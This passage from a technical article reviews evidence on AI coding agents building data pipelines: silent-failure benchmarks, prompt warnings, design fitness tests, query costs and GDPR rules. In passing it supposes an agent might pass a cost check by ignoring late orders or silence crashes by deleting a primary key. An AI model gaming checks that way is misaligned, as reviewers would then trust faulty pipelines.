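Kothari gave 40 tasks to eleven models from eight organisations and asked each for five pipelines per task. Kothari told them that the code would run once per batch, the database would keep its tables between runs, and the pipeline would have to store any history it needed, but did not mention late or duplicate data. The agent had up to three attempts to pass a snapshot test. After a failed attempt, it received the error message or some of the mismatched rows.

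After the agent stopped, Kothari ran its code under several schedules with late events, out-of-order changes, duplicates, a crash followed by a retry, and a backfill. Two tasks also added a new column to the source data, which crashed some pipelines but never caused a silent failure.

| Model | Passed the snapshot test | Silent failures among those that passed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 7.0% | 1.5–14.5% |
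| Claude Opus 5 | 100.0% | 16.7% | 8.5–26.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 99.5% | 35.2% | 22.7–48.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100.0% | 45.3% | 31.9–59.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100.0% | 48.2% | 32.8–63.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 99.5% | 50.2% | 38.0–62.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 52.2% | 37.4–66.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97.9% | 52.4% | 38.6–66.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 99.5% | 54.7% | 39.1–70.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 99.2% | 73.7% | 60.6–85.7% |
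| Codestral | 86.0% | 79.2% | 67.2–89.9% |

Between 86% and 100% of each model's pipelines passed the snapshot test, but the share of those that later failed silently ranged from 7.0% to 79.2%. The silent-failure rates leave out pipelines that crashed. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both had perfect snapshot scores, but Sonnet 5's silent-failure rate was almost seven times GPT-5.6 Sol's. The intervals are too wide to rank most of the models, and even the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 is inconclusive.

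A silent failure here means at least one schedule produced a wrong table. The schedules are deliberately harsh, and a pipeline that mishandles duplicates may run correctly for months if duplicates are rare. The figures therefore measure how many pipelines contain such a fault, so 48.2% is not the chance that a retailer's revenue figure will be wrong tomorrow.

Some weaker models also made errors in ordinary incremental work. When events arrived over several batches, in order and without duplicates, Codestral's pipelines were right only 60.8% of the time. Leaving out pipelines that failed this easier test lowers the silent-failure rate for eight of the eleven models, by up to 16.1 points, but does not change it for GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5.

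Repeated data caused more trouble than late data. Every model had a lower pass rate on its worst schedule with duplicates, crashes or backfills than on its worst schedule with late or out-of-order events. Sonnet 5 passed at least 98.9% of the time with late events and with out-of-order events, but only 51.8% of the time on its worst schedule with repeated data. Opus 5 did worst when a crash was followed by a retry, which 84.3% of its pipelines handled correctly.

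Kothari also repeated the experiment with newly written pipelines. The rates moved by at most 5.9 points, and most of the same tasks failed again, including all five that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed the first time. When Meng and colleagues repeated their tasks, an agent often succeeded on one attempt and failed on another. The delivery faults in Kothari's experiment look more systematic, so asking the same agent to try again probably won't remove them.

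### What happened when the prompt included a warning

An obvious remedy is to tell the agent what may go wrong. Kothari added a paragraph to the prompt warning that events might arrive late, out of order or twice, that the pipeline might crash and restart, and that someone might run a backfill. In a separate test, Kothari left out the warning and instead told the agent to store each event in a history table and calculate the result from that table.

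| Model | Addition to the prompt | Silent failures | Crashes and other errors | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | None | 52.2% | 30.5% | 67.5% |
| | Warning | 35.1% | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| | Design | 0.0% | 32.0% | 32.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | None | 48.2% | 9.0% | 51.0% |
| | Warning | 10.5% | 37.0% | 44.0% |
| | Design | 54.4% | 14.0% | 61.5% |
| Opus 5 | None | 16.7% | 5.0% | 21.0% |
| | Warning | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
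| | Design | 0.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 7.0% | 0.0% | 7.0% |
| | Warning | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The warning eliminated every observed silent failure for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. That does not establish a true rate of zero. With no failures in 40 tasks, a common rule of thumb puts the 95% upper bound at about 3/40, or 7.5%. (Opus 5's remaining errors were requests that the model's provider refused, so there was no pipeline to crash.)

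For Sonnet 5, the warning mostly replaced silent failures with crashes. Silent failures fell from 48.2% to 10.5%, while crashes rose from 9.0% to 37.0%, so the share of pipelines that failed in either way fell only from 51.0% to 44.0%. The warning had led the model to declare primary keys, which forbid two rows from sharing an id. The database then rejected duplicates, but the model had often written no code to handle them, so the pipeline stopped.

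### Why a crash is usually cheaper

That is still a considerable improvement, because a crash usually does less harm. If the retailer's pipeline crashes on Monday night, the table still shows Sunday's figures on Tuesday morning, when an engineer sees the error, fixes the code and runs it again.

If the pipeline instead reports 675 for a store that took 425, the manager may order too much stock or pay a bonus that nobody earned. Kothari suggests that such an error might be discovered a quarter later. Until then, the reviewer who approved the code will have no reason to doubt that decision. Once the error is discovered, somebody has to work out when it began, correct three months of tables and tell everyone who used the figures.

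A rough calculation shows that the warning's benefit depends on how much worse a silent failure is than a crash. Without the warning, about 42 of every 100 Sonnet 5 pipelines had only silent failures and 9 crashed. With it, the numbers were about 7 and 37. If every failure is equally harmful, the warning reduces total harm by only 14%. If a silent failure is ten times as harmful as a crash, the warning reduces total harm by 75%, from 429 units to 107.

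A crash is sometimes worse than wrong data. A bank may prefer fraud alerts based on slightly wrong data to no alerts at all, and a crash that nobody notices can leave managers using old figures for weeks. An engineer in a hurry, or an agent told to get the job running, might also stop the crash by deleting the primary key, so that the job fails silently again.

The benefit of crashing also depends on the database. Kothari ran every pipeline in DuckDB, a small database engine that enforces primary keys. BigQuery, which Google's Data Engineering Agent uses, does not enforce them. According to Google Cloud's *Use primary and foreign keys*, engineers must make sure the data obey any key they declare, or queries may return wrong results. AWS's *Table constraints* describes primary keys in its Redshift warehouse as informational only.

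Snowflake's *Overview of constraints* explains that Snowflake doesn't enforce constraints on standard tables because checking very large tables would slow down loading. On any of these platforms, many of Sonnet 5's crashes would probably have been silent failures. A reviewer who sees a primary key in the code should check whether the database enforces it. If it doesn't, the pipeline needs a separate test for duplicate ids before it updates the revenue table.

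### An instruction that left something out

Prescribing a design removed all observed silent failures for Haiku 4.5 and Opus 5, without making Haiku 4.5's crashes much more common. But Sonnet 5's silent failure rate was 54.4% with a prescribed design, compared with 48.2% when the prompt prescribed nothing. The instruction didn't help Sonnet 5, though the difference is too uncertain to show that it did harm.

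All of those failures involved duplicates, and Kothari traced them to the wording of the prompt. The model was instructed to insert an event id "only if it is not already present" in the history table. Kothari had believed that this instruction was complete, but it didn't cover two copies arriving together. Sonnet 5 often followed it literally and left out any safeguard against duplicates within a batch, which is how 425 became 675.

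Sonnet 5 included such a safeguard in 67 of the 200 pipelines it wrote under this instruction. On duplicates, 40.3% of those 67 crashed and none failed silently. Of the other 133, none crashed and 72.2% failed silently. Kothari looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, so the explanation needs further testing, but the SQL shows exactly how the second copy gets in.

Companies often give agents a standing set of coding rules, which Kothari notes could serve as a permanent warning. But if the rules leave something out, every pipeline the agent writes could leave it out too. Anyone who adds a rule about duplicates should test the resulting code on a batch with two copies of one event.

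### How far the results apply

Kothari wrote or oversaw all 40 tasks alone, and nobody else reviewed them. Thirty of the tasks began as drafts from language models or templates. The correct solutions all store new events the same way, so the results on duplicates may depend partly on that method. Every test ran in DuckDB, so the models' difficulty with duplicates might reflect the SQL that DuckDB supports. Running the same tasks on a second database would help show whether it does.

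The benchmark also counts a pipeline as wrong if it drops late events, because the complete log includes them. This would be the wrong test for a retailer that has decided to ignore orders more than three days late. The reviewer would need to apply the same cut-off when calculating the reference result.

Kothari asked four practising data engineers to attempt five of the tasks, to see whether the tasks themselves made duplicates harder to handle than late data. They returned 19 pipelines. Among those the tests could assess, three of seven handled late events correctly and three of seven handled out-of-order changes. Six of nine handled duplicates, six of nine a crash and retry, and five of nine a backfill. The engineers therefore did worse when data arrived late or out of order than when data or runs were repeated. Almost all the models showed the opposite pattern, even on the same five tasks.

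This is some evidence that the models' weakness isn't just due to the tests' difficulty, but it is not evidence that engineers write better pipelines. Of the engineers' seven pipelines that counted towards their overall rate, four (57.1%) failed silently, which is within the models' range of 0% to 68% on those tasks. The engineers were also unpaid and did not get the feedback that the agents received between attempts. With so few results, one or two different pipelines could change the comparison.

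### Running the pipeline again before accepting it

A reviewer can apply the same condition to the retailer's pull request. The reviewer first works out the expected table from the complete list of orders, either by hand or with a query that the agent didn't write. Each of the following tests then starts with an empty copy of the pipeline's tables.

1. **Run it twice.** Deliver all three orders, then deliver exactly the same batch again. Revenue should be 425 both times.
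2. **Put a duplicate in one batch.** Deliver e1, e2 and two copies of e3 together. Revenue should still be 425.
3. **Hold one order back.** Deliver e2 and e3, then e1 the next night with the orders of 3 March. Revenue for 2 March should go from 325 to 425, and the row for 3 March should not include e1.
4. **Reverse a correction.** Deliver a correction of e3 from 250 to 25, followed by the original. Revenue should end at 200.
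5. **Interrupt a run.** Stop the pipeline after it has stored the orders but before it updates the revenue table, then restart it. Revenue should be 425.
6. **Backfill a day.** Process 2 and 3 March without Ben's first order, then rerun 2 March with all three orders. Revenue for 2 March should be 425. If "repeat" means that a customer has bought before, and Ben also bought something on 3 March, that day's count of repeat customers should rise by one.

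The reviewer should compare the whole table each time, because revenue may be right while the repeat-customer count is wrong. Crashes are also worth recording separately from wrong figures. It helps to use the same database engine as in production, so that a primary key behaves as it will after release.

If there is time for only one test, running the pipeline twice is the quickest. The full set of tests can also be quick. Kothari could test a finished pipeline under all its schedules in about 1.2 seconds, without a language model. The datasets were small, but a reviewer can also use a small extract.

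For a pipeline already in production, engineers can rebuild the table from scratch and compare it with the one the nightly runs produced. A match does not prove that the underlying logic is still idempotent, although the dbt documentation describes such a rebuild as proof. If the stored orders contain e3 twice, both tables may show 675, and the comparison will find no difference.

Passing all six tests doesn't prove that the pipeline is correct under every delivery. Kothari says the same of *ArrivalBench*, which can cover only a finite number of schedules. A pipeline might handle a crash and a late correction separately but fail when they happen on the same night. The tests also can't show that "repeat customer" means what the manager intended, because every run uses the same definition.

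Tests also cannot detect an order that never arrives. If an app created a subscription through Shopify's Admin API, Shopify automatically deletes it after eight consecutive failed deliveries. The retailer's online orders would then stop arriving, and a pipeline that had passed every test would report low revenue without raising an error. A common precaution, which Shopify describes, is a separate job that periodically fetches data the receiver might have missed.

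## Checking that the design fits the existing data platform

Even if the retailer's pipeline reports 425 for 2 March no matter how the orders arrive, it may still fit the platform poorly. Architecture fitness depends on properties that a reviewer can't judge from the figures in the finished table.

| Property | Question about the retailer's pipeline |
|---|---|
| Grain | Is one row per store per day detailed enough for what people will ask next? |
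| Update method | Does each run rebuild the whole table or process only what has changed? |
| Reuse | Does another table already define daily revenue? |
| Direction of dependencies | Does the pipeline read shared tables, or a report that another team built for itself? |
| Running cost | How much data does one run read? |
| Ownership | Who repairs the pipeline, and who may change its definitions? |
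| Spread of failure | Which other tables go wrong if this one does? |

Good code style, such as clear names and tidy formatting, helps an engineer read a query, but a neatly written query can still reread the whole order history every night.

Each layer of tables should read only from earlier layers. If the finance team's revenue table read from a store manager's dashboard, someone who edited the dashboard could change the company's accounts.

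The benchmark *DAComp* gives a rough measure of how far failures spread. It first scores each table in a pipeline using correct inputs from the earlier tables, then scores the pipeline in sequence and gives no credit to a table that depends on a wrong one. GPT-5, the best of the seven models in the 2025 results, scored 62.0 on the first measure and 30.8 on the second. A reviewer can use lineage to trace the spread on a real platform. Snowflake (2026) released a feature in May that lets a user select a column and see every upstream and downstream table that uses it highlighted.

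### The cost of a nightly rebuild

Suppose the retailer stores 2 TB of order events and receives 20 GB of new ones each day. The agent writes a query that recalculates the revenue table every night from the full history. An incremental pipeline would read only the new events. Google Cloud's *BigQuery pricing* listed $6.25 per tebibyte (1.1 TB) in June 2026 for customers who pay by the amount of data their queries read.

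| | Full rebuild | Incremental update |
|---|---|---|
| Data read each night | 2 TB | 20 GB |
| Data read each year | 730 TB | 7.3 TB |
| Yearly cost | about $4,150 | about $41 |

These figures leave out the free tebibyte each account gets every month. They also apply only if the history stays at 2 TB, perhaps because the retailer deletes events after 100 days. If the retailer keeps every event, the history will reach 9.3 TB within a year. The nightly rebuilds will then read about 2,060 TB over the year and cost $11,700, while the incremental update will still cost $41.

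Despite the hundredfold difference, $4,100 a year may be less than the retailer would pay an engineer to make the incremental version safe. A rebuild from the full history picks up late orders automatically, while many of the incremental pipelines in Kothari's tests failed on late or repeated data. The reviewer could reasonably accept a nightly rebuild of one table. But the same design will cost almost $100,000 a year if the manager later wants hourly figures, or over $200,000 a year if the agent builds 50 tables this way, even at one run a night.

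The reviewer can't always recognise an expensive query by reading it. BigQuery charges for all the data in the columns that a query selects, and adding a `LIMIT` to return fewer rows doesn't reduce the charge. A filter for yesterday's orders reduces it only if engineers have organised the table by date, for example by partitioning it so that each day's rows are stored separately. Otherwise, a query that looks incremental in the pull request may cost as much as a full rebuild.

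Some organisations reserve computing capacity instead of paying for each query. For them, the rebuild may not increase the bill, but it takes capacity from other pipelines and may delay them.

### Two correct figures for revenue

Now suppose the finance team already maintains a table called `finance_daily_revenue`, which subtracts refunds from the day of the original sale. On 5 March, Ana gets 50 back for a faulty item she bought on 2 March, so the finance table shows 375 for store 12 on 2 March. The agent was asked for a table of daily revenue and wrote its own definition, which adds up the order amounts and gives 425.

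Both tables pass their tests, but the tests define revenue differently. The agent's test compares revenue with the sum of the order events, while the finance team's test compares it with orders minus refunds. As a result, the store manager may report revenue of 425 in a meeting where the finance director reports 375.

The gap can also widen later. If the finance team decides to exclude gift cards, the engineer who updates the finance table may not know that the other one exists. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Jaisri et al., 2026) describes the same risk in ordinary software, where a developer fixes the original function but misses the copy.

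The simplest fix is for the agent's pipeline to read revenue from the finance table and add only the repeat-customer count. But the pipeline then depends on that table, so if the finance team publishes its figures at noon, a manager who needs them at 7 a.m. will have to wait. The manager may also want sales before refunds, for example to plan staffing. That figure would be legitimate but would need a different name, such as `gross_sales`. The reviewer has to ask the manager and the finance team which case applies.

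People may not notice that the agent has made this choice. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026) cites work by Konrad and colleagues on coding agents that make architectural decisions "that nobody reviews as such". Konrad and colleagues also found that changing the wording of a prompt was enough to change the structure of the resulting system. So a manager who asks for "a table of daily revenue" may get a second definition of revenue, while one who asks the agent to "add repeat customers to our revenue table" may not.

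### Writing a test for a design

An architectural fitness function is a test of one design property, usually an automated one. The term comes from Ford, Parsons and Kua's book *Building Evolutionary Architectures* (2017). Software teams already use tools such as ArchUnit to enforce architectural rules in this way, as Canedo (2026) notes in *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*. The retailer could write one fitness function for each of the two faults above. In simplified Python, they might look like this:

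```python
# Cost: one nightly run may read at most 60 GB
assert estimated_bytes("store_daily_revenue") <= 60_000_000_000

# Reuse: only approved tables may use the raw order amount
approved_tables = {"finance_daily_revenue"}
for table in tables_using("order_events.amount"):
    assert table in approved_tables
```

The cost test uses the warehouse's estimate of how much data the query would read, so the query doesn't have to run. The full rebuild would read 2,000 GB, so it fails the 60 GB limit. That limit leaves room to reread a few earlier days when late orders arrive. An agent could pass the test by ignoring late orders, so the reviewer should run the delivery tests as well.

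The reuse test checks lineage, so the agent's table fails because it uses the raw order amount and isn't on the approved list. The test would also catch a copy called "sales", which an easier test that looked for two columns called "revenue" would miss. However, it also blocks harmless uses, such as a table of average order values. Somebody then has to add that table to the list, which at least prompts a discussion of why it needs the raw amounts. If the agent can edit the list in the same pull request, the reviewer should treat that edit as a design decision.

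A team can also limit costs while the pipeline is running. Google Cloud lets customers cap the bytes billed for a query and set limits for a user or a project. This protects the budget, but a query that exceeds the limit fails, so the manager has no new figures that morning.

Engineers don't always fix the violations that a check finds. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites an industrial study in which engineers had removed fewer than half of the detected violations after four months. The architects often changed the model of the intended design instead of the code. That is the right response when the rule is out of date, but a team that does it routinely will end up with a design that nobody chose, even though the tests pass.

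### What a test cannot decide

A program can fairly easily test cost, update method, direction of dependencies and the number of downstream tables, because it can read them from query estimates and lineage. It can also check that the pipeline has a named owner, but not that the owner knows about the pipeline or will respond when it breaks.

Checking the table's grain takes more judgement. A program can confirm that the table has one row per store per day, but someone has to judge whether that will still be useful for the next request. Daily customer counts, unlike daily revenue, can't simply be added up to get a monthly figure. Suppose a repeat customer is someone who orders twice in one day, and Ana does so on 2 March and again on 9 March. The table shows one repeat customer on each day, so if head office asks for March's total and an analyst adds up the rows, Ana is counted twice.

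An engineer who knew that head office wanted monthly figures would keep an intermediate table with one row per customer, store and day. If nobody was going to ask for those figures, the engineer would leave the table out, because it costs money to store and holds more personal data than the manager needs. An engineer cannot tell from the agent's code or the orders of 2 March whether anyone will want the monthly figures.

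### Evidence on the design of agents' code

Studies of duplication and maintainability in agents' code have mostly covered general software. None of the three below examined pipeline repositories, so they can only suggest what a pipeline reviewer might find.

Huang and colleagues analysed 617 pull requests to crewAI, an open-source Python project. They compared each new function with every function already in the repository and recorded the highest similarity in each pull request. The average was 0.287 for agents' pull requests and 0.153 for humans'. They excluded functions that someone had only moved or renamed, but the paper doesn't explain how they scored pull requests that add no functions. If those counted as zero, part of the gap may mean only that agents add functions more often.

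Reviewers didn't seem to object. Huang and colleagues found that people commenting on a larger set of Python pull requests expressed more neutral or positive emotions towards agents' work than humans'. They suggest that plausible code makes reviewers less vigilant. Reviewers may also be less emotional when no colleague is involved, and a sentiment model trained on general English can't separate the two explanations.

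Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, tested maintainability more directly. They removed the bodies of some functions from existing software and had an agent rewrite them until the code passed the original tests. A second run of the agent then had to make a further change, starting from the agent's version or the human original. Across four models and four benchmarks, agents did worse on agent-written code in 12 of 16 comparisons. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, from 45.2% to 32.0% of tasks.

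Standard measures of complexity mostly failed to explain the difference. Small changes in how the code validated inputs and handled errors were better predictors. This makes it harder to turn maintainability into a fitness function, because the measures that are easiest to automate missed most of the problem. The models were older, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and each attempted a task only once per starting version.

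The volume of agents' work may matter as much as its quality. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) reports frequent repeated text values and overly complex functions in agents' bug fixes. In a pipeline, a repeated text value might be a list of closed stores that an agent copied into five queries. The paper attributes the differences between agents largely to how many pull requests they made and how much code they changed. It recommends treating duplication and high complexity as triggers for closer review.

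*DAComp* provides the closest evidence on pipelines. In 30 of its tasks, an agent reads a business request and an existing repository, then writes an engineering specification. A language model scored the specifications against criteria written by experts. GPT-5 got 63.9 out of 100, and the other six models got between 45 and 53. In another 50 tasks, agents changed an existing repository to meet a new requirement. GPT-5 got every component right in 20% of them. That score depends on the data in the tables, so an agent could pass while duplicating a definition or rereading years of historical data.

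### Design documents that agents draft and people sign

Writing these decisions down and having someone sign them is one way to make them visible. *A-SAW* (Klatt, Di Grazia and Schneider, 2026) describes such a process at a large industrial software organisation. An agent drafts an architecture document from diagrams of the existing system, a catalogue of approved component names and a folder of background material. The agent must mark missing information as a gap instead of filling it with plausible text. For every design decision, it must give at least one alternative and the reason for rejecting it.

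An automated check then looks for components that aren't in the catalogue. Finally, the architect responsible for the document and either the chief architect or the system's owner sign it. The retailer could apply the same process to an agent's plan before it writes any code. A document that listed an incremental update as the rejected alternative would draw attention to the nightly rebuild. If the head of finance had to sign, the second definition of revenue would probably come up too.

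Klatt and colleagues scored 45 documents for completeness, consistency, traceability and ease of maintenance. For 13 of them, the agent regenerated an existing human document from its original background material. The median score rose from 67% to 89%, and the scores varied much less between documents.

This is good evidence that the agent can produce complete and consistent documents when the background material is good, but weak evidence about design, because the agent was documenting features people had already designed and the scores didn't measure whether those designs were right. The 13 documents were also unreviewed first drafts, so the scores can't show whether the signatures improved anything. A single language model from the same family as those that wrote the drafts did all the scoring, and the drafts were labeled as agent-generated.

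For the interviews, thirteen architects and engineers each generated a document and reviewed it during a half-hour task. Nine found or suspected at least one error, and in one case the agent had described the wrong component entirely. The four who found none lacked both knowledge of the feature and time to review it. One participant used to consider whether a solution would work in production, but now checks "whether the arrow is correct". A signature based only on that check would not have prevented the retailer's nightly rebuild.

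### Would lineage and house standards solve the problem?

The agent may have produced a bad design because it had too little information. If the retailer gives it the platform's lineage and a set of house standards, it can find the finance table and follow a rule such as "update large tables incrementally". This might well prevent both faults in the example.

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOpt*, come close to testing the first half of this reply. They used tasks from Snowflake Labs' *data-eng-bench*, in which an agent works on a dbt project connected to a large retail warehouse. Another AI agent reorganised the working environment beforehand. Among other changes, it built a database listing where each table was, what it contained and which files each script wrote to. The results on 73 test tasks were:

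| Model | Tasks passed before | Tasks passed after | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 50.7% | 53.9% | $16 | $8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.6% | 61.2% | $183 | $79 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.5% | 63.0% | $434 | $216 |

The agents found what they needed at about half the cost but were hardly more successful. This suggests that most of their remaining failures didn't come from an inability to find tables. However, the benchmark scores whether the agent completed the task, and Li and colleagues didn't measure whether agents reused more existing tables, so better lineage could have improved the designs without changing the pass rate.

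More information didn't always help either. When the reorganising agent tried to put every possible column value into one large file, the working agent explored more and costs rose. The reorganising agent also introduced a tool that split SQL statements incorrectly, and the fault went unnoticed through four rounds of optimisation.

The evidence on house standards is mixed. Canedo gave six models the same architectural rules in five formats, from plain prose to formal code contracts, and asked them to build a small task-management program. The format made little difference to Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose average scores ranged from 8.33 to 8.50 out of 10. It made more difference to weaker models, with gaps of up to 2.42 points. The agents started from an empty directory, so the experiment didn't test whether they would fit their work into an existing platform.

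Canedo also cites two studies with contrasting results. In *Constraint Decay*, adding architectural constraints to a fixed specification lowered performance by an average of 30 percentage points. In *CodeSpec*, agents passed 71.8% of complex tasks when they could run the architectural rules as checks during their work, and 43.8% when they received the rules only as text. If the *CodeSpec* result holds for pipelines, the retailer would do better to let the agent run the cost and reuse tests than to describe them in a standards document.

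Standards also go out of date. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* cites research showing that most software projects contain outdated references to code at some point. If the finance team replaces its revenue table in April and nobody updates the standards, an agent that follows them in May will build on the old table. Even an up-to-date rule to reuse the finance table will give the wrong figure if the manager wanted sales before refunds.

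## Which data governance rules a generated pipeline can break

A pipeline that reuses the finance team's revenue and costs little to run may still use customers' data unlawfully. The retailer's order events contain email addresses, which are personal data (information about an identifiable person). If the retailer is based in the EU, it must follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. The GDPR covers the retailer's European business wherever its customers live, so it protects Ben in the United States as well as Ana. An agent that masked emails only `WHERE country = 'Germany'` would leave Ben's exposed.

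Under the GDPR, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is the controller. In the example this is the retailer. A company that handles the data on the controller's behalf, such as the data warehouse provider, is a processor.

Suppose the agent writes this query, so that it can recognise customers who come back on a later day:

```sql
CREATE OR REPLACE TABLE store_daily_revenue AS
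SELECT store, DATE(time) AS day,
       SUM(amount) AS revenue,
       ARRAY_AGG(DISTINCT customer_email) AS customers
FROM order_events
GROUP BY store, day;
```

The row for store 12 on 2 March then contains revenue of 425 and a list with Ana's and Ben's addresses.

### From the legal text to a line of code

The last column breaks the rule on data minimisation. Article 5 of the GDPR requires personal data to be "limited to what is necessary" for the purpose, and the manager asked for a count. The query could use the addresses to calculate the count and store only the result. But what is necessary depends on the question, so if head office might want monthly counts, someone has to confirm that before the agent keeps a row for each customer.

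Article 5 also sets the purpose limitation rule, under which the retailer may use the addresses only for the purposes it collected them for, or for compatible ones. It collected them to send receipts. Counting repeat customers is a new purpose, but the GDPR treats statistics as compatible if suitable safeguards are in place. Under its recitals, the explanatory notes that precede the articles, the result should also be an aggregate and should not support decisions about a particular person. A count of one repeat customer for store 12 meets that description. A later pipeline that runs `INSERT INTO discount_mailing SELECT customer_email` falls outside it because the pipeline uses people's purchases to decide whom to contact. A person has to compare the new use with what customers were told, and consider how it might affect them and whether they have consented.

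Storage limitation means keeping data in an identifiable form no longer than the purpose requires. The step `INSERT INTO order_history SELECT * FROM new_orders`, which helps the pipeline recognise repeated orders, will eventually break this rule if nothing ever deletes the rows. The GDPR doesn't give a number of days. Someone has to choose one, considering how late a duplicate can arrive, how far back engineers run backfills and how long tax law requires sales records. Making an anonymous copy for reports doesn't remove the need to delete the original, according to the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). (The EDPB is the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators.)

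The fourth principle, accuracy, applies to data about people, so a store total of 500 instead of 425 would not normally break it. But the join that counted Ben's order twice could also set `is_repeat_customer = TRUE` in his customer record, and `COALESCE(country, 'Germany')` would fill a missing country with a guess. The controller must take reasonable steps to correct such errors, taking into account how it uses the data. A wrong flag hardly matters in a count of thousands, but it matters to Ben if the retailer uses it to decide who gets a refund without a receipt. Someone who knows how the flag is used has to decide how much checking is enough.

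Article 25 requires the controller to build these principles into its systems, both when it chooses how to process the data and during the processing. For a generated pipeline, that duty begins at about the time the agent drafts its plan. By default, the pipeline should also process only the data needed for each purpose and limit who can see it. If the table contains emails, a `GRANT` statement that lets every store manager read it probably breaks this rule. A person must decide who needs which columns, and the GDPR allows them to weigh the cost of a safeguard against the risk.

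Article 30 requires a written record of the purposes, the kinds of people and data, the recipients, any transfers abroad and, where possible, the planned deletion dates. If the agent writes an `EXPORT DATA` statement that sends a file to a marketing agency, the record becomes wrong as soon as the pipeline runs. Lineage can help fill in the columns and the destination, but it doesn't show the purpose or whether the new table belongs to an activity the retailer has already recorded.

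Transfers of personal data outside the European Economic Area need a specific legal ground, such as a European Commission decision that the destination protects personal data adequately, or standard contract clauses that the Commission has approved. In BigQuery, an agent can set the storage location in a short statement such as `CREATE SCHEMA reporting OPTIONS (location = 'US')`. The code will run even if the retailer has no legal ground for the transfer, so someone has to check that one covers this recipient and these data.

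### Why a hash does not make the table anonymous

If the reviewer objects to the emails, the agent may replace them with `TO_HEX(SHA256(customer_email))`. This is a hash, a function that turns any text into a fixed-length code and cannot be run backwards. The same address always gives the same code, so the pipeline can still identify Ana when she returns on another day.

The stable code also makes her easy to identify. Anyone with a list of email addresses can hash each one and look for matches, and an ordinary laptop can hash a million in a few seconds. The retailer has such a list in its customer table. A keyed hash, which mixes a secret key into the calculation, stops outsiders from doing this, but the retailer holds the key and can still match the codes. If the agent writes the key into the code, everyone who can read the repository has the key too.

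Hashing personal data is at best pseudonymisation. The legal definition, set out in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), covers data that nobody can attribute to a particular person without additional information, which the organisation must keep separately and protect. A keyed hash can meet this definition if the key is well guarded, but a plain hash in the same warehouse as the customer table may not.

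Identification doesn't require a name either. According to the EDPB's draft, identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. In one of its examples, an advertising company receives only pseudonyms and uses them to follow visitors across websites. The pseudonyms are personal data for the company even though it never learns who the visitors are. A store manager who offered a discount to whoever had Ana's code would be using the code in much the same way.

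Removing the codes may not be enough, because the EDPB warns that even totals can relate to an individual. If a small store had only one order on 3 March, its revenue for that day would be what one customer spent, and a colleague who saw Ben at the till could tell from that figure how much he paid. The retailer could hide rows with very few customers in any version it publishes, though the store manager would still need them.

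### Personal data for one company and not for another

*EDPS v SRB*, which the CJEU decided on 4 September 2025, concerned people who had lost money when Banco Popular, a Spanish bank, failed. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, invited them to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It sent 1,104 comments to the consultancy Deloitte, each labelled with a random 33-digit code. Only the SRB could link a code to the person who wrote the comment. Some commenters complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, that nobody had told them their comments would go to Deloitte.

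The Court's press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025), explains that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone, because pseudonymisation may effectively prevent a recipient from identifying anyone. But the SRB's duty to inform people arose when it collected their comments, so the Court assessed that duty from the SRB's perspective. The SRB had to tell them that Deloitte was a recipient, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The case concerned the data protection law for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the GDPR defines personal data and pseudonymisation identically.

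The retailer can still identify its customers, so the hashed table remains personal data both for the retailer and for an analytics agency that works on its instructions. The EDPB gives a nearly identical example and explains that a processor must take the controller's perspective. Otherwise a company could escape the law by outsourcing the work.

An independent university that receives the table for its own research might be in Deloitte's position, but that depends partly on how the agent creates the codes. Nobody could recalculate the SRB's random codes from a name, whereas the university could hash a list of addresses and find Ana. If the retailer used random codes and kept the lookup table to itself, the university couldn't find her that way, though her purchases at 09:10 and 18:20 might still single her out. A contract forbidding the university to identify anyone wouldn't be enough either,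 because in the EDPB's view such a ban doesn't count as a legal prohibition and should only complement technical measures.

Some of this may change. The draft guidelines were open for comment until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*. The European Commission has also proposed a narrower definition of personal data in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. In February, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) urged lawmakers to reject the new definition because it went beyond the Court's case law.

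On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, agreed its own position. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Council would keep the present definition of personal data and add an Article 25a on when pseudonymised data are personal. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, which draws on the privacy group noyb, says the Council's text would narrow the GDPR's scope, regularly leaving out user IDs and similar codes. The two accounts could both be right, since a new article can narrow what a definition covers without changing its wording.

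None of this is law yet. As of 10 November, Parliament had not agreed its position, and EU leaders were aiming to finish all the simplification packages by the end of 2027. According to Lewis Silkin, the change would do little for the retailer's own table, because the data would remain personal for a controller and its processors.

### Showing customers' data to the agent

The agent may break the rules before it has written any code, because the GDPR's definition of processing includes consulting, using and transmitting data. If the agent runs on a model hosted on the provider's computers and reads ten sample orders, the retailer has sent its customers' addresses to the provider. The retailer can also send personal data by accident. When a load fails on a badly formed value, the error message may include that value, and the agent reads the message to repair the code.

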